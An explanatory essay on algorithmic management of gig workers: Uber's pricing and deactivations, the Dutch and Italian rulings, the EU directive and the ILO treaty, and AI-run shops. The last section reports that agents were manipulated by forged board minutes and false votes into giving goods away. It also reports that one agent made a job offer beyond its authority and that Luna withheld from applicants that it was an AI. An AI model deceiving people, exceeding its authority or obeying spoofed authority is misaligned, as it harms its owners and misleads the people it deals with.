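Two drivers can be paid at the same rate, yet one can earn less because the platform gives the other better trips. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) studies this at a large Asian ride-hailing company, which it calls Platform X. All the company's drivers had the same fare schedule and received 79.1 percent of what the passenger paid.

Platform X scored each driver by the points they had earned over the past 30 days. Drivers earned points for the hours they spent carrying passengers, with more points at times when the company wanted more cars. When a request came in, the software looked for drivers within about three kilometers and gave priority to those with higher scores. A driver who had worked the unpopular hours from four to six in the morning could therefore get better trips at seven than one who had just started.

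Drivers whom the algorithm favored earned 8 percent more an hour. They waited less for each request and got more requests, including more from passengers who rarely cancel. The economists ruled out several other explanations, including faster driving and a better choice of location. They also used weather and air quality in drivers' hometowns as instrumental variables, since these may affect how long someone works but presumably not how well he drives. This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of years, though it comes from a different company and kind of algorithm.

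Chen and colleagues simulated the market without the preference. With fares held fixed, too few drivers would work during most hours, and the company's revenue would fall by 12 percent. If the company could reset its fares, it would raise them by 7.79 percent. About a tenth of drivers would switch to more flexible schedules, and they would gain 3.51 percent more from working for the platform, compared with their alternatives. Drivers from outside the city, who already tend to work long hours, would be worse off. According to this model, the preference helps the company, its passengers and some of its drivers, but harms drivers who want flexible hours.

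Chen and colleagues cite work by Ming, Tunca, Xu and Zhu in which surge pricing leaves passengers and drivers better off and raises the platform's revenue. Binns and colleagues interpret Brodeur and Nield's study of weather shocks in New York as showing that dynamic pricing can reduce drivers' income. Neither study settles the dispute in Britain. Surge pricing under a fixed commission passes part of every fare increase to the driver, but the system Uber introduced in 2023 does not have to.

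### What drivers can still refuse

Platform X's drivers can see their score and the formula behind it, but one of Uber's drivers at the workshop described guessing whether offers had slowed because he had just refused two. He then felt pressure to accept the next one whether it suited him or not. Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*, reports Uber's reply that it does not adjust a trip's price based on a driver's behavior or acceptance record, and that dynamic pricing raises pay on less attractive trips. But even if drivers are wrong to believe that refusals are punished, the belief would make them accept more trips.

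Drivers in the interviews that Sharp collected differ in how they use the right to refuse jobs. Vladimir estimates that he accepts about 18 percent of offers. His account shows that an experienced driver can refuse most offers and keep working, though he works seven days a week and plans to quit. Khurram takes nearly every job, even when he thinks the pay won't cover his costs, because someone else will take it if he doesn't. Mehmet objects to a countdown that gives him about six seconds to decide whether a trip is worth it. A union chose these drivers to make a case against dynamic pay, so their accounts can't show how common such experiences are.

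The management scholar Lindsey Cameron interviewed and observed ride-hailing drivers for seven years. Her study, published in 2024, found that many liked the work because it gave them frequent choices, even though each choice was narrow. Some followed the app's suggestions, while others manipulated the information they gave it. She argues that both groups came to see themselves as skilled and kept working hard for the company. Cameron, Conzon and Lam report in *Selling the self*, a review of research on platform work, that skills such as gaming Uber's surge pricing are of little use on another platform, and that the typical driver stays less than six months. Quitting may be a driver's most effective form of refusal, but it does little to change the system if new drivers keep joining.

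Drivers also resist by collecting evidence. Some asked passengers what they had paid, until Uber banned the question. Vladimir keeps screenshots of fares he thinks are wrong and sends them to Uber, which replies each time that the payment matches the time and distance. Mehmet says when support staff promise to escalate a complaint to a specialist team, they mean to close it. Drivers have achieved more by pooling their records, because only files from many drivers could show that Uber tends to keep a larger share of larger fares. One driver's screenshots can show that Uber kept half of a particular fare.

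### Whether the algorithm is in charge

Uber's support staff told Khurram that the system had determined his pay. He answered, "you're still controlling that system", and the evidence mostly supports him. Uber's managers decided to stop using a fixed commission, remove passengers' fares from drivers' statements and leave waiting time unpaid. They can also reverse such decisions. In December 2024 the company began showing drivers its average weekly share, but not its share of each trip. On a call with investors in February 2024, its chief executive described the goal as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

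That remark is hard to reconcile with Uber's denial that it adjusts prices to drivers' behavior, because he also spoke of price estimates "based on the driver". Both statements could be true if behavior affected which trips a driver saw but not what those trips paid. As Platform X shows, the selection of trips alone can change hourly earnings. In either case, he was describing a strategy the company had chosen.

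In a traditional minicab office, a dispatcher decides who gets each job and can hear a driver's objection on the spot. Uber's software took over that work, and the discretion moved to the people who choose what the software maximizes and within what limits. A Dutch court took a similar view in 2021, calling algorithmic management a "modern relationship of authority" between Uber and its drivers, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. A later Dutch ruling reportedly found that drivers can be self-employed. But whatever their legal status, Uber sets fares and allocates rides, as the 2021 court observed.

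Drivers have therefore lost control mainly to Uber rather than to its software. A company loses control to a machine when its managers want a different result and can't get it, as happened at Knight Capital for 45 minutes. No comparable case at Uber is publicly known. Uber wanted to match trips and drivers more profitably, and in the British data its surplus per hour went up. Minimum pay for waiting time or a published commission might therefore help drivers even if the software stayed the same.

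Uber's managers may still not have chosen every result. Probably nobody at the company decided that Vladimir should get £7 for a trip that once paid £10, or knew in advance which drivers would gain from dynamic pricing. A system that estimates prices from past behavior can produce patterns that its designers never looked for. If managers learned that one group of drivers was earning less for no good reason and could not correct it, they would have lost some control to the system as well.

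Little public evidence shows how well Uber's staff can predict or explain what an individual driver earns. They can surely predict averages. Outside researchers reached an R² of 0.89 with a simple linear model and data from 258 drivers, and Uber has the code and data from every driver. Individual offers are harder to predict. If pay for a trip typically varied by £9 around its average, even that model's predictions would typically miss by about £3. Uber's staff could presumably look up the inputs for a particular offer, but those inputs might not explain why the pay was £3 lower than expected. Amazon's supply chain staff needed hundreds of person-hours to answer a comparable question about stock.

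The replies Vladimir gets are weak evidence of what Uber's staff know, because a support worker with a script may know far less than an engineer. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber could not use trade secrets to justify withholding information needed to explain algorithmic decisions (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). Uber's claim of secrecy implies that it has something to disclose, but not necessarily a reason for every fare. The new case in Amsterdam could require Uber to explain how it set particular drivers' pay, which would be a better test of what its staff know than anything published so far.

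## Dismissal by software and the right to human review

Uber drivers can refuse a trip if they think the fare is too low, but they get no more trips once Uber closes their account. Platforms call this deactivation, and it can be a brief suspension or a permanent dismissal. European law protects workers against it mainly by requiring a person to take part in the decision, but this does little to protect them if that person approves whatever the software recommends.

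### The Amsterdam rulings of April 2023

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, and they sued in Amsterdam to find out how the company had decided. Uber said that its software had flagged suspicious behavior and that staff on a risk team in Krakow, Poland, had then investigated each case. Two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. The drivers received a notice that they had broken Uber's terms, but nobody spoke to them or asked for their side.

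The district court accepted Uber's account and held that the decisions were not automated, because two employees made them, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary reports that the court found Uber had not shown that the same two employees' work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had seen no example of the risk team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

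The first court had asked whether people took part, while the second asked what they did and expected Uber to prove it. Three of the four drivers won, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati. They had sued for information, so the ruling did not reopen their accounts. Eurofound reports that in October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

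The court also ruled that day on Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator's April 2023 summary lists what the drivers wanted to see, including their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how Ola allocated rides. The court treated the fraud scores themselves as automated decisions. Ola had already lost on a related point in 2021, when the district court ordered it to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) identify this as the first time a Dutch court recognized a right to such an explanation.

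### What Article 22 requires

All these drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Losing one's income easily meets that test. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, express a view and contest the decision.

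The word "solely" leaves a loophole. If any human involvement were enough to avoid the rule, a company could pay someone to press a key, so the Amsterdam court required involvement that made a difference. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another part of the loophole in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score can be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a fraud score that a risk team nearly always follows.

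Nobody has settled how much human involvement is enough, and two Dutch courts reached different conclusions on identical facts. In March 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority proposed guidance that would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when a case calls for it.

The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber suspended drivers when its systems classified them as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. The French regulator CNIL, which helped with the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention".

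Uber is appealing the fine. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) quotes Uber as saying that the policies ended years ago. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that it deactivated 126 people in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out the fraud suspensions. A proper review of all 126 cases, at 45 minutes each, would have taken one person about two and a half weeks.

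PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automating decisions. A company could meet those conditions even if a person could have made the decision instead. If that had been the law from 2018 to 2022, the case against Uber would have been different.

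### Foodinho and the death of a courier

On 1 October 2022, Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence while delivering food for Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo. The platform then messaged him about the deactivation of his account. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, investigated and published its findings in *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

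Foodinho told the investigators that an employee had disabled the account by hand so that nobody else could use it. The software required a reason from a fixed list. The list had no entry for death, so the account's status became "disabled", with "other" as the reason. The system also sent couriers a message whenever their status changed, and the company had no version of this message for a courier's death. In Ashby's terms, the software had fewer responses than it needed. A person had made the sensible decision to disable the account, so a rule requiring human decisions would not have prevented the message.

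The authority had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021, partly because the company had not properly told couriers how its algorithms worked (Wikilabour, 2021). GRC World Forums adds that couriers had no procedure for reaching a person or contesting a decision, such as one that excluded them from work. The authority ordered the company to create safeguards.

By early 2023 the company had a procedure for deactivations. Staff periodically searched its data for signs of misuse. A courier under suspicion got an email, lost access to the app at once and had six days to reply. If he did not reply, the company closed his account and sent a second email. If he did, an operations team read his answer and decided. The company handled "blocks" separately, for problems such as an expired document or holding too much of customers' cash. The software sent the notice of a block automatically,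 and a person restored the account once the courier had fixed the problem.

In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and blocked 53,861. About 36,500 couriers made at least one delivery that year, so there were roughly three blocks for every two active couriers.

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million for its handling of the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that the company's standard messages did not mention the right to contest a deactivation or block. The authority ordered the company to rewrite them and to have trained staff check the algorithm's decisions, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024), and banned it from using facial recognition to verify couriers' identity. Other violations had little to do with dismissal, such as the app tracking couriers'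 locations even after they had closed it (University of Padova Human Rights Centre).

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) goes further than Article 22. It covers decisions that software either takes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the software's decisions as a formality. But governments must write the directive into national law, and a courier generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone.

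Those national laws must require platforms to tell workers which automated systems they use, which kinds of data and main parameters the systems take into account, and how much weight each parameter has. Platforms must also disclose their grounds for suspending or closing accounts. Workers must get this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Platforms must give a fuller version to workers' representatives, and to the authorities on request.

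Platforms must employ enough people to oversee the systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Amazon's retail buyers had no such protection when they changed an order. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers. If it finds that decisions have violated someone's rights, it must prevent this from happening again, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

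Under Article 10(5), only "a human being" may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or take a decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect, and name a contact person to discuss it with the worker. The worker may ask for a review and must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

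Some of the drafting is loose. The platform must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". If that means the original decision, a driver who takes ten days to ask for a review could get an answer after the correction deadline. Article 10(5) also does not specify what the human being must look at, or for how long. The competence and training requirements apply to those who oversee the systems and to the contact persons, so a platform might argue that they do not apply to whoever signs a suspension.

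The right to review also has a large exception for self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaint rules. Many self-employed drivers might fall into that group, though Article 10(5) would still protect them.

Governments may give workers more than this minimum but not less. Their laws were due by 2 December 2026, and several were not ready. In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to apply only from 1 January 2027. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the German government had published no draft by 28 September, three days after the upper house asked it for a bill. Germany therefore almost certainly missed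 the deadline. Hungary had not begun when the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*. Until their governments act, drivers in these countries must rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

### ILO Convention No. 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and the UK, Argentina and Chile were among those that abstained.

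The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires each country that ratifies it to make platforms tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor them or generate decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of any decision generated by such a system that significantly harms their working arrangements or access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if the decision withholds their pay or suspends or closes their account. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in all this, and countries must prohibit deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

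| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | ILO Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions covered | Solely automated, with serious effects | Taken or supported by software | Generated by software |
| Must a person decide on a suspension? | Yes, unless an exception applies | Always | Not specified |
| Review on request | Required if the company relies on contract or consent | Written reply within two weeks | "As appropriate", without unreasonable delay |
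| Position in December 2026 | Applies | Deadline for national laws has passed | Not in force |

Because the treaty's terms are vague, each country can decide what "appropriate" means. It can implement the treaty through laws, collective agreements or court decisions. After consulting employers and unions, it may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers that raise special problems. It must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which could limit what a worker learns. The delegates ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance.

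Bot Populi objects that platforms do not have to disclose what their algorithms are designed to achieve or what role people play in supposedly automated decisions. Without knowing that role, a worker can hardly tell whether a review was real. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a preliminary legal analysis, acknowledges the compromises but considers the treaty a useful basis for national law, bargaining and lawsuits.

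The convention will come into force 12 months after two countries register their ratifications, so even if two had ratified it on the day it was adopted, it could not have applied anywhere before June 2027. It covers only platform workers. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that the same risks exist outside platform work, so a warehouse employee or someone whose shop manager is a language model may face similar software without the same right to review.

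### The arithmetic of a caseload

Foodinho's figures for 2022 allow a rough estimate of the work needed for a human to review every deactivation and block. Suppose a full-time reviewer works 1,650 hours a year, or 99,000 minutes. Suppose also that a careful review takes 45 minutes, enough time to read the file, check the location data, call the courier and write down the reasons.

| | Cases in 2022 | Minutes per case with one reviewer | Reviewers needed at 45 minutes per case |
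|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivations | 6,369 | 15.5 | 2.9 |
| Deactivations and blocks | 60,230 | 1.6 | 27.4 |

At a labor cost of €30 an hour, careful reviews of the deactivations would cost about €143,000 a year, which is small beside a €5 million fine. Reviewing the blocks just as carefully would bring the total to about €1.36 million, but someone can check the expiry date on a document in a minute. If three reviewers spent one minute on each block, they would have about 38 minutes for each deactivation, compared with less than five minutes per case if they divided their time equally among all the cases.

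This choice matters because the directive defines restrictions broadly enough to include Foodinho's blocks. A platform that had been issuing blocks automatically would need a person to decide on each one, which might take time away from harder cases. Sorting the cases avoids this, but whoever writes the categories then determines which couriers get a careful review. If the software filed a false accusation of fraud as a paperwork problem, a person would spend only one minute reviewing it.

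Some platforms will hire fewer reviewers than they need. A regulator could look at how often reviewers reverse the software's decisions, but that rate is as ambiguous as the number of overrides at Amazon. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers catch every mistake, they reverse 5 percent of its decisions. If it is wrong in 25 percent and they catch only a fifth of the mistakes, they also reverse 5 percent, but one in five of the software's decisions still wrongly costs a worker an account after human review.

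Figures on appeals also cover only the decisions that people contest. KFF, an American health policy research group, reported in January 2025 that patients or doctors appealed only about 12 percent of private Medicare insurers' treatment refusals in 2023, and that the insurers reversed about 82 percent of those. Software did not make all of the refusals, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among refusals that weren't appealed may be much lower. Still, a review that starts only on request doesn't help people who never ask, and a dismissed courier may find new work before he learns that he can request one.

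A better test is to give a random sample of cases to a second team that cannot see the software's recommendations. If this team would have kept open many accounts that the first reviewers closed, the first reviewers are probably following the software's recommendations. The directive's two-yearly evaluation could include such a test, but does not have to.

### What a reviewer needs besides time

A reviewer also needs information that the software did not have. Suppose the software flags a driver for a long detour, which the location data confirm, but only the driver knows that the police had closed the road. A reviewer with the same data will still agree with the software, however long they spend on the case. This makes Uber's failure to hear its drivers more serious than how quickly its staff worked. Foodinho did ask couriers for their side before closing an account, though it suspended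 them while they answered. The directive guarantees reasons and a contact person, but it does not expressly require a platform to hear the worker before it decides.

A competent reviewer understands both the job and the software. For example, a reviewer who has delivered food knows that a restaurant can keep a courier waiting for half an hour, and one who understands the fraud model knows which patterns it tends to misclassify. Neither kind of knowledge fully protects against automation bias, which also affected the experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

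Finally, a reviewer must be free to disagree, and protection from dismissal secures only part of that freedom. Like an Amazon buyer who changes an order, she takes the blame if she restores an account and the driver then commits fraud. If she wrongly confirms a deactivation, the driver stays off the platform and no one may ever discover the mistake. A company could correct for this by checking a sample of confirmed deactivations as closely as it checks restored accounts that go wrong.

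### Whether oversight rules legitimize flawed systems

The public policy scholar Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies, compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also thinks the rules do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and let the agencies and vendors responsible for it shift the blame to the person overseeing it. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it, and that the public then have a say before the agency adopts it.

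The first Uber ruling fits Green's argument well. The presence of two employees in Krakow persuaded a judge that the decision was not automated, and for two years it protected the system from closer examination. Green's remedy is harder to apply to companies, which do not normally need public approval for their software. The closest equivalent in the directive is its requirement that platforms consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system.

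But the appeal court could reject the symbolic review only because the law required a real one. Without Article 22, the drivers would have had a much weaker claim to an explanation, and the Dutch authority could not have fined Uber for leaving people out of its decisions. The requirement also makes deactivation more expensive, which gives a platform some reason not to flag drivers on weak evidence. And a reviewer who sees the same mistake 20 times can report a fault that no individual driver could detect. These are good reasons to keep the rules, as long as regulators check what reviewers achieve and not just whether a platform employs them.

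Even a good internal review leaves control with the platform, which hires the reviewers, sets their caseload and chooses what they see. Drivers get a hearing and a chance of reversal, but only someone outside the company can overrule it, and that can take years. The case that led to the 2026 fine began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, and Sterling reports that a group that helped them is only now preparing a lawsuit for compensation.

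## Shops managed by language models: Project Vend and Andon Market

The software at Uber and Foodinho applied rules that people had written, but in a few small shops since 2025, a language model has also written many of the rules. The AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents run businesses, began with Project Vend, a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a larger shop, Andon Market, on a shopping street in the same city. That summer its AI manager recommended dismissing an employee, and Andon Labs did so.

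### A month of running an office shop

The first phase of Project Vend lasted about a month in the spring of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius ran the shop using the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was told to earn a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic staff, on Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

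People did much of the work. Andon Labs's employees stocked the shelves for an hourly fee paid from the shop's budget. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real email.

Claudius found suppliers of unusual products quickly and refused requests for dangerous ones. It was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the metal cost, and the shop's worst loss came from selling cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. On a product that cost $8 and sold for $10, that discount would turn a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss.

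An employee pointed out the problem with the discount. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or exactly how it ended. A manager like this gives the owner a new kind of disturbance to deal with, in addition to those the shop already faces.

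Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. It still thought AI middle managers could plausibly appear before long, because better tools and stronger models could probably fix most of the failures, and because an AI that costs less than a person doesn't have to be perfect.

### More tools and an AI chief executive

The second phase supported some of that optimism. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gained a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory display that always showed what each product had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to the company's offices in New York and London, and weekly losses mostly stopped. Claudius still couldn't pay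 suppliers itself, so every purchase went through a person.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also put Claudius under a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets and received reports on a separate Slack channel. In one message, it required its approval for all financial decisions and forbade prices that left a margin below 50 percent. The two companies hoped that pressure from a manager would stop Claudius from giving so much away.

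The number of discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and free items fell by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which give up the whole price of a product. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

Discounts can fall steeply without saving money if refunds rise. Suppose the shop gave 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 before Seymour arrived, at a total cost of $300. After an 80 percent cut in discounts and a tripling of refunds, it would give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, at a total cost of $340. Anthropic does not publish the real amounts, but it suspects that the shop became profitable despite its chief executive.

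### Why the supervisor shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses

Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic attributes their common blind spots to this. A second reviewer catches more errors when its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. Suppose Claudius accepts 20 percent of the requests it should refuse. If Seymour is equally fallible but its errors are independent, both accept only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of bad requests, so the review removes four-fifths of Claudius's errors. If Seymour instead accepts 80 percent of the bad requests that Claudius has accepted, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent get through, and the review removes only a fifth of the errors.

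Some customers presumably deserved a refund, so the real approval rate does not measure how often Seymour was wrong. But Seymour saw the requests that Claudius already favored, described in Claudius's words, which would have made them harder to refuse even for a different model.

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful. The models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A new title and some sales targets changed Seymour's writing more than its decisions. The two agents sometimes chatted all night, in one case congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". This case resembles the stacked delegation that Park describes, in which a vendor's training narrows what a firm can get from a model. More forceful instructions eventually reduced the nighttime conversations and the unwise discounts, so the limits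 here were not completely fixed.

Required procedures helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. Claudius was just as eager to please, but it could quote a sensible price once it had looked up the cost. Seymour usually added no such information. A checklist also preserves lessons from one day to the next, which matters because Claudius had given up discount codes and then forgotten why.

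People wrote those procedures, so part of the improvement came from moving pricing decisions back to people. It is hard to determine how much, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic's judgment that the procedures were among the most useful changes is credible, but it did not test them separately. It also rated Clothius, one of the new agents, a success. Clothius had a separate job, designing and ordering custom T-shirts and stress balls, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

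The agents still needed people to keep them within the law. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a January price for onions. Seymour called the idea "brilliant" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents each, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price. Another employee then pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, responded to a report of shoplifting by offering the person who reported it a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage.

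### The Wall Street Journal test

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff had mostly stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company let Wall Street Journal journalists try both versions of it in their newsroom. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) notes that the journalists quickly manipulated it. Joanna Stern wrote in the Journal that December that reporters had persuaded the first version to cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, and gave it away.

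The second version had a chief executive agent, Seymour, to enforce discipline, so one reporter attacked Seymour's authority. She presented a forged document describing the shop as a public-benefit corporation devoted to fun among the newspaper's employees. She also presented minutes of a board meeting that had suspended the chief executive's power to approve spending. The two agents discussed the papers, accepted them, and made everything free again. By the end the business was more than $1,000 in debt.

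Something similar had happened at Anthropic during a vote on the chief executive's name. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius believed this and, after a further suggestion, announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour.

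In both cases an agent accepted a claim about who was in charge because someone typed it confidently. A human shop assistant who received strange board minutes could phone the owner, but Claudius and Seymour could only ask each other, and a third agent with the same training and documents would probably have agreed with them. Andon Labs could have prevented the free-for-all by requiring a person with a verified account to approve any price below cost. This check would have worked no matter how easily the model was fooled, but it would also have taken a decision away from the agents.

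### Andon Market

Andon Labs gave its next agent more money and freedom. The startup signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and let an agent named Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", according to the launch announcement quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop sold candles, prints, games and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI. Luna watched the shop through security cameras and communicated by email and telephone.

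Andon Market's website describes the shop as "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and carries a message signed "Luna, Owner". But Luna owned nothing, and Andon Labs held the lease and employed the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that, "for now", "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Luna decided on its own when to tell applicants that it was an AI. It did not always do so unless they asked, and explained that mentioning it in the listing would "likely deter good applicants".

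Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the storefront, apparently because of a mistake with a menu of locations. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that it also ordered too many candles. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee asking if someone could come in. Mona, the agent running a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, made similar mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

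John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the digital psychiatry division at a Boston hospital, visited the shop in June to buy two mugs. Customers ordered by speaking to Luna on a blue telephone, but Luna was offline. A shop assistant could ordinarily have completed the sale in a minute, but this shop had been set up so that only Luna could, and nobody had authorized the employee there to accept cash, a card or an online payment. The two visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, receiving contradictory instructions and payment links that did not work. The mugs were broken when they arrived.

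The bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in TIME. At that rate, about $7,800 a month, the remaining money would last about eight more months, far less than the lease. But the drop exaggerates the underlying loss if it includes the cost of fitting out the shop, and the unsold candles still have value. Many new boutiques with human managers also lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs did not run a second shop for comparison. The company says it never expected a profit, although it gave Luna profit as a target.

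### The dismissal of an employee

Before Andon Market hired anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing a report by The Decoder, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would bring a formal warning under the handbook, and further lateness would bring dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, Luna should have issued a formal warning after about the fourth shift.

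Luna lost track of the handbook and recorded only six of the employee's 17 late arrivals. On one of those 17 occasions, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Andon Labs also alleges that the employee made private purchases on the company card and was absent from the shop floor. Other employees said that Luna had told them not to worry too much about being late.

In July 2026 Andon Labs intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna proposed a formal warning. After people at the lab replied that they had already spoken to the employee several times without effect, Luna recommended dismissal. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna suggested a person break the news in a conversation, and someone at the lab did. Andon Labs made the case public in mid-August.

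| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the rule on lateness | Luna |
| Noticed that nobody was applying it | Andon Labs |
| Asked whether the employee should stay | Andon Labs |
| Proposed a formal warning | Luna |
| Supplied the history of earlier conversations | Andon Labs |
| Recommended dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation | Andon Labs |
| Told the employee | A person at Andon Labs |

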